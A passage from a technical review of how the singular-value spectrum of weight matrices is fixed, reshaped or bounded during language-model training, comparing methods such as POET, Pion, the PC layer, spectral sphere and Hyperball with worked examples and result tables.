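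The best rotations align the singular vectors of $W_0$ with those of the target, and the remaining error is the difference between the two spectra. If the target is a large square matrix with a Gaussian spectrum and a root-mean-square singular value of 1, a Gaussian $W_0$ of the same scale can match it almost exactly. A flat $W_0$ with singular values of 1 leaves an error of 55 percent of the target's Frobenius norm, and using the best common singular value, 0.85, reduces this only to 53 percent.

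A Gaussian $W_0$ is equally bad at matching a flat target, so a fixed flat spectrum is a disadvantage only if the model needs unequal singular values. Language models seem to need them, since training with AdamW makes some singular values much larger than they were at initialization. This supports the explanation, but the model might still perform well with a different solution.

A fixed scale can also limit expressiveness. *Pion* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the loss is $\tfrac12\|W-2I\|_F^2$ and the weights start at the identity. Because the singular values stay at 1, only orthogonal matrices are reachable, and the identity is the closest of them to $2I$. The weights never move, even though the gradient is $-I$, because any rotation away from the identity increases the loss. The target's spectrum is as flat as the starting one and differs only in scale. A Llama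 model can partly correct its scale, because its normalization layers multiply each entry of a vector by a learned number. The correction is limited because each set of these numbers acts on several weight matrices at once.

A 1,000-by-1,000 Gaussian matrix can be updated in 1,000,000 independent directions, but only 1,000 of them change its singular values to first order. A random update therefore has only about 3 percent of its length in those 1,000 directions. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) measured the share of actual updates that leaves the spectrum unchanged. This share was so close to 1 that the paper's plots use a logarithmic scale to make differences visible. So keeping a Gaussian spectrum fixed removes very little from any single step, although the removed parts could add up over thousands of steps.

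A fixed flat spectrum is a much stronger constraint. It removes about half of the degrees of freedom of a square matrix and about 19 percent of those of a 512-by-1,376 matrix. This reduction is probably the best argument for the expressiveness explanation, because it applies at every step and doesn't depend on a particular target.

In *ManifoldFlow*, Yi and Song (2026) tested flat spectra directly in smaller networks. They compared matrices whose singular values were fixed at 1 with matrices whose singular values could change within limits, using the same optimizer for the directions in both. On Covertype, where the task is to predict forest types from map data, learning the singular values raised accuracy from 74.4 to 85.8 percent with Adam. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy by 2.4 points with Adam but lowered it by 3.0 points with plain gradient descent.

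Yi and Song's largest gains were in recurrent language models, an older design that reads text one token at a time. In one of these models, they constrained only the output matrix, which computes a score for every possible next word, and perplexity fell from 256 to 212 with Adam. Singular values of 1 limit the size of these scores and therefore how confident the model can be. The learned singular values mostly moved together, so changing the spectrum's scale seems to have mattered more for this model than changing its shape.

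### The argument from hyperspherical energy

Qiu and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on how evenly a layer's neurons point in different directions. If $\hat w_i$ is the weight vector of neuron $i$ rescaled to length one, the layer's hyperspherical energy is

$$\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{1}{\|\hat w_i-\hat w_j\|}.$$

The energy is high when some neurons point in nearly the same direction and low when they are well spread out. Earlier work by members of the same group links low energy to better generalization. Gaussian neurons have uniformly random directions, so their energy is low. Multiplying a Gaussian matrix by fixed rotations does not change its distribution. Qiu and colleagues conclude that POET keeps the energy low, and suggest that this may explain why the Gaussian schemes beat the uniform one.

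But random orthogonal matrices have the same symmetry as Gaussian matrices and slightly lower energy. Every term of the sum is exactly $1/\sqrt2$ for a 512-by-512 orthogonal matrix, and the average term for a Gaussian matrix of that size is about 0.07 percent larger.

The proof has a more basic limitation, because it applies only to rotations chosen without reference to $W_0$. Training chooses $R$ and $P$ using gradients that depend on $W_0$, and such rotations can raise the energy considerably. Take $W_0=\operatorname{diag}(2,0.5)$, with neurons as columns, as in Qiu and colleagues' notation. The two neurons are perpendicular, and each term of the energy is 0.71. Now let $P$ be a rotation by 45 degrees:

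$$\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix}\cdot\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}\approx\begin{bmatrix}1.41&1.41\\-0.35&0.35\end{bmatrix}.$$

The singular values are still 2 and 0.5, but the neurons are now only 28 degrees apart, and each term has risen to 2.06. This can't happen to a square matrix with a flat spectrum, since its neurons stay perpendicular under any rotation. If low energy were the main advantage, the uniform scheme should have done best.

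Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues counts against the energy explanation. The matrix $R$ rotates all the neurons of a layer together and leaves the energy exactly unchanged, while $P$ mixes the neurons and can change it. With a fixed number of trainable parameters, dividing them equally between $R$ and $P$ gave lower perplexity than using them all for $R$, so the extra freedom helped more than preserving the energy exactly.

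Qiu and colleagues found that the energy stayed low when they trained a 60-million-parameter model with POET, and that it was higher with AdamW. This is better evidence than the proof because it describes the rotations learned in training, but it still doesn't explain why the uniform scheme failed.

Small spectral norms don't explain the ranking either. One of the generalization bounds that Qiu and colleagues cite contains the product of the spectral norms of all layers. This product is 1 for uniform-spectrum matrices, while each factor is between about 1.6 and 2.6 for normalized Gaussian matrices. The bound therefore favors the uniform spectrum, which did worst.

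### Later spectrum-preserving methods

Pion, the optimizer of Shi and colleagues, preserves the spectrum without storing separate rotations. Three of POET's authors also worked on it. They write that learning $R$ and $P$ as separate variables can cause spikes in the loss and makes momentum harder to design, which qualifies the earlier claims about POET's stability. If $G$ is the gradient for $W$, the basic Pion update is

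$$W\to e^{-\eta A}\,W\,e^{-\eta B},\qquad A=GW^\top-WG^\top,\quad B=W^\top G-G^\top W.$$

Transposing $A$ or $B$ reverses its sign, so both exponentials are rotations and the singular values stay the same. In practice, Pion adds momentum, keeps update sizes consistent across matrices and replaces $e^X$ with $I+X+X^2/2$. Stopping at $I+X$ damaged convergence and the spectrum, for much the same reason that one Neumann term was too few for POET.

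In a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 54 billion tokens, Pion reached a validation loss of 2.735, compared with 2.723 for Muon, and both did much better than AdamW. On eight benchmarks, Pion averaged 47.7 percent and Muon 46.3 percent. All three optimizers used the same peak learning rate, chosen to suit AdamW, so these small differences between Pion and Muon could change with tuning. Pion's steps took about 3 percent longer than Muon's and 44 percent longer than AdamW's. The design experiments tested step size, momentum and approximations of the exponential, but not the initial spectrum, so they don't answer the question about flat matrices.

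Shi and colleagues also trained a 60-million-parameter model without any normalization layers. AdamW and Muon made some progress and then failed because the gradients overflowed, while Pion completed the run of 9.6 billion tokens. Pion's fixed spectrum is a plausible reason for its success, since it keeps the weight matrices from growing. An optimizer that held only the largest singular value fixed might have worked as well, so the result is stronger evidence for controlling the spectrum's scale than for preserving its shape. In a 200-layer model with normalization, the short-term fluctuation of the training loss was only about 4 percent smaller with Pion than with AdamW or Muon.

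Keeping the spectrum fixed seems to do less harm when it comes from a trained model instead of a random matrix. Zhu and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a later training stage in which a language model is trained on problems whose answers a program can check. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than 3,000 updates changed the singular values by only about 0.01 percent of the weights' Frobenius norm. Resetting the singular values to what they were before this stage, while keeping the new directions, preserved most of the improvement. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, had altered the same model's spectrum far more.

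Zhu and colleagues then held the spectrum fixed during reinforcement learning and applied AdamW to the singular directions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way needed 260 updates to match the accuracy that ordinary AdamW reached after 400, and was 2.2 percentage points more accurate after 400 updates. Pretraining had already adapted these singular values to language, whereas a model trained with POET has to learn language with singular values drawn at random.

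## Reshaping the spectrum in language-model pretraining

Language models trained on different texts develop similar spectra, but starting a new model with such a spectrum to speed up learning gave no benefit in the one experiment that tested it. Changing the relative spread of the singular values throughout training has worked better, as long as the values remain far from equal. Other recent methods control only the size of the weights, and much of their benefit seems to come from better-sized training steps.

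### Copying the spectra of trained models

Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, began by measuring eleven trained GPT-2-style models that differ in size and language. The Frobenius norm rose almost linearly with depth in the two matrices whose outputs join the residual connection, which are the attention output matrix and the narrowing matrix of the MLP. In the last few layers the spectra also became more concentrated, meaning that fewer directions did most of the stretching. Garbers and Oh measured this with the effective rank,

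$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j},$$

which equals the number of singular values if they are all the same and 1 if only one is nonzero.

They turned these trends into three rules for random initialization. The first changes only scale. It replaces the network's single standard deviation with a target $s(z)$ for each type of matrix at each relative depth $z$. The target rises with depth for the two output matrices, falls for the combined query, key and value matrix, and falls slightly for the widening MLP matrix.

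The second rule keeps these scales but makes the singular values decay faster. It multiplies the $i$-th largest of $n$ singular values by

$$e^{-\lambda i/n},\qquad \lambda=5(1-z),$$

and then rescales the matrix until its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}n_{\text{out}}}\;s(z)$ again. The third rule starts from the second and multiplies each type of matrix by a constant that brings its scale to the level of the trained models.

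In the first layer, where $\lambda$ is close to 5, the decay shrinks the middle singular value, relative to the largest, to about 8 percent of what it was, and the smallest to less than 1 percent. This would raise an MLP matrix's condition number from 3 to about 450. In the last layer, $\lambda$ is zero and the decay has no effect. As printed, the formula therefore concentrates the spectra of the early layers most, whereas the trained models had their most concentrated spectra in the last layers. This makes the experiment a better test of copying the scale of trained spectra than of copying their shape.

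Garbers and Oh used each rule to train a 24-layer model the size of GPT-2 medium on about 6 billion tokens. One of their baselines copied all weights except the token vectors from a trained Chinese model. BLiMP, in the last column, tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one.

| Initial weights | Validation perplexity | WikiText-103 perplexity | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
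| Standard | 21.68 | 51.9 | 80.0% |
| Standard, but with deviation 0.08 | 22.20 | 51.9 | 80.9% |
| Copied from the Chinese model | 21.68 | 49.4 | 80.9% |
| Trained-like magnitudes | 22.06 | 51.3 | 76.2% |
| Magnitudes and decaying spectrum | 22.24 | 53.8 | 80.6% |
| The same, rescaled to trained size | 21.93 | 52.1 | 80.0% |

None of the three rules beat standard initialization on validation perplexity. The differences are small, however, and every model used the same random seed. The worst rule is behind by 0.026 in validation loss. For comparison, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, retrained a 124-million-parameter Llama model with a new initialization seed or a new data order, and the loss curves differed by 0.011 and 0.016 on average. (Differences in final loss may be smaller than these averages over the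 whole curve.)

The first two rules give every matrix the same Frobenius norm, so comparing them is the fairest test of the spectrum's shape. Adding the decay raised the loss by 0.008, a difference too small to interpret from one run. Correcting the scale afterwards lowered it by 0.014. Garbers and Oh trust the broad negative result more than the ranking of similar runs.

Training partly overwrote the imposed profiles, which limits how much any initial spectrum could have helped, although some differences between the rules remained at the end. There is also reason to expect little from copying singular values alone, because a large singular value in a random matrix amplifies an arbitrary direction rather than one the model has learned to use. Even the Chinese model's weights, which kept both the singular values and their directions, only matched standard initialization on validation perplexity,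 though they did better on WikiText.

### How the PC layer works

Wang and colleagues' convergence theorem for linear networks requires bounded singular values throughout training. Their preconditioning layer, or PC layer, reshapes the singular-value spectrum of a weight matrix $W$ at every training step. The optimizer updates $W$, but the network computes with the reshaped version. After training, one can save the reshaped matrix as an ordinary weight matrix, so the finished model runs at its normal speed.

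The layer first estimates the spectral norm of $W$ by power iteration. Multiplying a vector alternately by $W$ and $W^\top$ turns it toward the top singular direction, and ten rounds per training step are enough because each step starts from the previous step's result. Dividing $W$ by this estimate gives a matrix $\tilde W$ with singular values between 0 and about 1. The layer then applies a polynomial with only odd powers. If $\tilde W=USV^\top$, then $\tilde W\tilde W^\top\tilde W=US^3V^\top$, and higher odd powers work the same way. The polynomial therefore changes each singular value separately and leaves the singular vectors unchanged, without computing a decomposition. Finally, the layer multiplies the result by the estimated spectral norm and by a learned scalar initialized to 1.

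The strongest of the four published polynomials is

$$g_4(u)=3.625u-9.261u^3+14.097u^5-10.351u^7+2.890u^9.$$

For a matrix with singular values 2, 1 and 0.2, dividing by 2 gives 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which the polynomial maps to 1.00, 1.02 and 0.35. Multiplying by 2 then gives 2.00, 2.04 and 0.71. The singular value of 2 is unchanged, the smallest grows by a factor of 3.5, and the condition number falls from 10 to 2.9.

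The polynomial has no constant term, so it maps zero to zero and can multiply a very small singular value by at most 3.625. Applying it to a square Gaussian matrix with a condition number of 3,700 would still leave a condition number of about 1,000. Wang and colleagues chose the polynomials to approximate a target that multiplies all singular values below a certain fraction of the largest by the same factor and sets those above it to 1. The fraction is 0.8 at level 1, the mildest, and 0.3 at level 4.

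### What the PC layer achieved

Wang and colleagues trained Llama models with 271 million parameters on 57 billion tokens and models with 1 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. They applied the PC layer to the attention output matrix and the three MLP matrices, at level 4 with AdamW and level 2 with Muon. The last column shows the number of tokens the ordinary model needed to reach its final loss, divided by the number the model with PC layers needed to reach the same loss.

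| Model | Optimizer | Reduction in validation loss | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271M | AdamW | 0.055 | 1.63 |
| 1B | AdamW | 0.070 | 2.0 |
| 271M | Muon | 0.006 | 1.07 |
| 1B | Muon | 0.012 | 1.13 |

Liu and colleagues tuned the peak learning rate for the ordinary models and reused it for the PC layer, so tuning doesn't explain the gains with AdamW. With Muon, the gains were no larger than the differences between seeds, although the 1-billion-parameter model also improved on eight of nine benchmarks. Switching from AdamW to Muon helped more than adding the layer. In the smaller model, Muon without the PC layer reached a loss of 2.483, compared with 2.540 for AdamW with it. The layer increased computation by less than 0.4 percent and peak memory by about 9 percent.

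The layer narrowed the spectra. Because the smallest singular value of a trained matrix can be almost zero, Wang and colleagues measured this with a modified condition number, the largest singular value divided by the average of the smallest tenth. In the 1-billion-parameter AdamW models, its geometric mean over the treated matrices ended at 17.3 without the layer and 7.7 with it. Over all the attention and MLP matrices, including the untreated query, key and value matrices, it ended at 42.4 without the layer and 25.0 with it.

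Random matrix theory predicts a mean of about 5.5 for untrained Gaussian matrices of the treated shapes, which the level 4 polynomial would lower to just under 2. Training therefore spread out the singular values in both models, and the PC layer kept the spread close to that of an ordinary random initialization. The better-performing model did not have flat spectra at the end of training.

The layer's effect on scale complicates the comparison. It leaves the largest singular value unchanged and increases the others, which raises the root-mean-square singular value of the treated matrices by about 60 to 70 percent at initialization. It also magnifies updates along weak directions by up to 3.6 times, much as a higher learning rate would. Attributing the whole gain to the narrower spectrum would require a control with larger initial weights and a flatter learning-rate comparison.

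An ablation at 271 million parameters shows how much scale matters. The numbers are changes in validation loss relative to the ordinary AdamW model.

| Scale after the polynomial | Without learned number | With learned number |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm not restored | +0.0447 | +0.0430 |
| Spectral norm restored | −0.0480 | −0.0547 |

All four versions use the same polynomial, but leaving out the restoration turned the gain into a loss. Without either the restoration or the learned number, the largest singular value of every treated matrix stays near 1, whereas ordinary training would let it grow. The learned number could in principle make up for this but hardly did. Its main benefit was removing spikes in the size of internal signals at the larger scale.

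The best polynomial strength depended on the optimizer. With AdamW, level 1 was slightly worse than no PC layer, and the loss improved with every further level. With Muon, level 2 was best, and stronger polynomials did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that Muon's even updates already keep the weights better conditioned, so strong reshaping removes useful differences between directions.

### Driving nearly all singular values to one

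The PC layer paper also tested an extreme variant, which replaces the usual polynomial with a chain of eight degree-5 polynomials that approximates the map sending every nonzero singular value to 1. The chain multiplies singular values near zero by about 20,000, so even one that starts at a thousandth of the maximum ends up almost at the maximum. Everything else stayed the same, including the restored spectral norm and the learned number.

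In the 271-million-parameter model, this flattening did worse than no reshaping under both optimizers:

| Optimizer | No PC layer | Default PC layer | Nearly flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.594 | 2.540 | above 2.594 |
| Muon | 2.483 | 2.477 | above 2.483 |

This is stronger evidence against a permanently flat spectrum than POET's poor result with uniform-spectrum initialization, because here the model could adjust the scale of each flat matrix.

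Wang and colleagues favor lost expressiveness as the explanation, but the chain also makes the weights harder to train. Suppose a direction of $W$ has a thousandth of the maximum strength, and an update reverses its sign. This changes almost nothing in an ordinary layer, but in the flattened layer the strength along that direction jumps from about $1$ to about $-1$. Square matrices have many weak directions, so noise in the gradients could cause many such jumps.

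Uniform-spectrum initialization also begins with equal singular values, but AdamW or Muon can then spread them out during training. The chain of polynomials instead pushes them back together each time the network uses the weights. The default PC layer already starts with a nearly flat spectrum. For the 2,048-by-5,632 MLP matrices of the larger model, the level 4 polynomial reduces the initial condition number from about 4 to 1.3. Applying the polynomial once before training and then removing it would show whether this nearly flat start contributes to the gain. The published ablations vary the polynomial's strength, the choice of matrices and the two scale factors, but always keep the layer in place.

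A smaller experiment also favors leaving some spread in the singular values. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, compared ordinary weight decay with six other ways of constraining the weights of a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, all with Muon. Three of the six came within 1 percentage point of weight decay's accuracy, and all three limited the largest singular values and let smaller ones differ. Pushing all singular values toward 1 came within 4 points, but not within 1.

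The harm from a flat spectrum may also depend on the matrix's role. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) describes a transformer that holds all singular values of the attention matrices at 1 but lets those of the MLP matrices grow. The query and key matrices then cannot inflate the attention scores, while the MLP can still amplify some directions more than others.

### Controlling size instead of spread

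Most of the recent methods that constrain weights during training do not change the relative spread of the singular values. The next table shows the result of applying the correction step of several methods to a matrix with singular values 4, 1 and 0.1. The spectral sphere method fixes the largest singular value, Hyperball fixes the Frobenius norm, and a spectral cap limits each singular value separately. The target is 2 for all three.

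| Correction | Resulting singular values | Condition number | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1, 0.1 | 40 | |
| Spectral sphere | 2, 0.5, 0.05 | 40 | Largest value |
| Hyperball | 1.94, 0.48, 0.05 | 40 | Total size |
| Spectral cap | 2, 1, 0.1 | 20 | Values above the limit |
| PC layer, level 4 | 4.00, 3.10, 0.36 | 11 | Relative spread |

Only the PC layer raises the weak directions relative to the strongest one even when no value exceeds a set limit. The other methods can affect the spread indirectly by changing the optimizer's updates.

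The optimizer in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* starts from a Gaussian matrix, rescales it to a chosen spectral norm (its largest singular value), and keeps that norm fixed during training. At each step, it computes the Muon-like update that leaves the largest singular value unchanged to first order, and rescales the matrix to remove any remaining drift. The other singular values can change freely below that value.

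In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, AdamW reached a validation loss of 2.588 after 23,000 steps. Muon needed 12 percent fewer steps to reach that loss, and the spectral sphere method 19 percent fewer, at a learning rate that suited AdamW best. But each step of the spectral sphere method took 11 percent longer than Muon's. The reported step counts and speeds imply that it used about 8 percent less computing time than AdamW, while Muon used about 10 percent less. A simpler variant, which only rescales the weights to the sphere before each Muon update, adds 1 percent to Muon's step time. It averaged 56.2 percent on the benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the full method and 55.3 for Muon. The full method also had the lowest and steadiest training loss in a 200-layer model, where AdamW's loss spiked often.

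**The total size.** Hyperball, from Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, can be added to any optimizer. If $R$ is the Frobenius norm of the initial matrix and $U$ the optimizer's proposed update, a step with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$W\to R\cdot\frac{W-\eta R\,U/\|U\|_F}{\big\|W-\eta R\,U/\|U\|_F\big\|_F}.$$

The root-mean-square singular value stays at its initial value throughout training, and $\eta$ directly sets the relative size of each step. Wen and colleagues considered fixing the spectral norm instead but found that the Frobenius norm takes much less computation. They argue that the two constraints act similarly as long as no single direction dominates the matrix.

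At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would need 20 to 30 percent more tokens to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10 percent more to match Muon with weight decay. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball reached a final loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the researchers picked the settings for both runs by hand. With Hyperball, the best learning rate also changed less with model size, by a factor of about 1.4 compared with 2 to 4 for the usual optimizers.

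These gains come largely from step size. Liu and colleagues defined the effective learning rate as $\eta/\|W\|_F$ and found that runs with very different learning rates and weight norms had almost the same loss curve if this ratio matched at every step. When they adjusted only the learning rate of Muon with weight decay to match the effective learning rate of a Hyperball run, the loss curves differed by 0.0012 on average, about a tenth of the difference between seeds. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the main difference between the methods to how step sizes evolve rather than to better update directions. Its analysis includes the angle between the weights and the update, which mattered little after early training.

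The match depends on normalization. In Liu and colleagues' model, removing the normalization of queries and keys raised the average mismatch from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Also holding the learned multipliers of the remaining normalization layers constant raised it to 0.018. The multipliers evidently help the network adapt to weights of a different size, so the initial scale may matter more in models without them.

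An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, compared Frobenius-norm and spectral-norm constraints within one optimizer. In a 600-million-parameter model with ordinary normalization, changing the fixed norm by a factor of five barely changed the final perplexity, which ranged from 15.30 to 15.33 for the Frobenius norm and from 15.28 to 15.31 for the spectral norm. The learned multipliers were smaller when the weights were larger.

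They then removed the standard learnable normalization layers from a 330-million-parameter model, keeping some normalization without learned multipliers. The best loss was 2.739 with a fixed spectral norm, 2.758 with a fixed Frobenius norm and 2.813 with plain Muon, which diverged at the highest learning rate. Fixing either norm helped more after this change, which left fewer other controls on size in the network. The 0.019 gap between the two constraints is too close to ordinary variation between runs to show that fixing the largest singular value is better.

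A function has Lipschitz bound $K$ if the distance between any two outputs is at most $K$ times the distance between their inputs. A matrix's smallest Lipschitz bound is its spectral norm. Newhouse and colleagues limited the spectral norm of every weight matrix after each training step and used these limits to calculate a Lipschitz bound for a whole transformer. They removed layer normalization and other standard safeguards. The same design diverged without the weight limits.

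Their 145-million-parameter model with a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2 percent of the time, compared with 39.4 percent for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required looser limits and four times as many tokens, and the calculated bound rose to $10^{264}$. This bound is a poor guide to actual behavior because the calculation assumes the worst amplification in every layer at once. On a sample batch, the largest internal value in the model that matched the baseline was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

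The size of the limit mattered more than the method of enforcing it. With the same number of tokens as the baseline and a limit of 8, scaling down the whole spectrum gave a loss of 3.582, and softly capping only the largest singular values gave 3.567. Both versions started from matrices whose singular values were all equal, so the experiment does not show whether this initialization helped.
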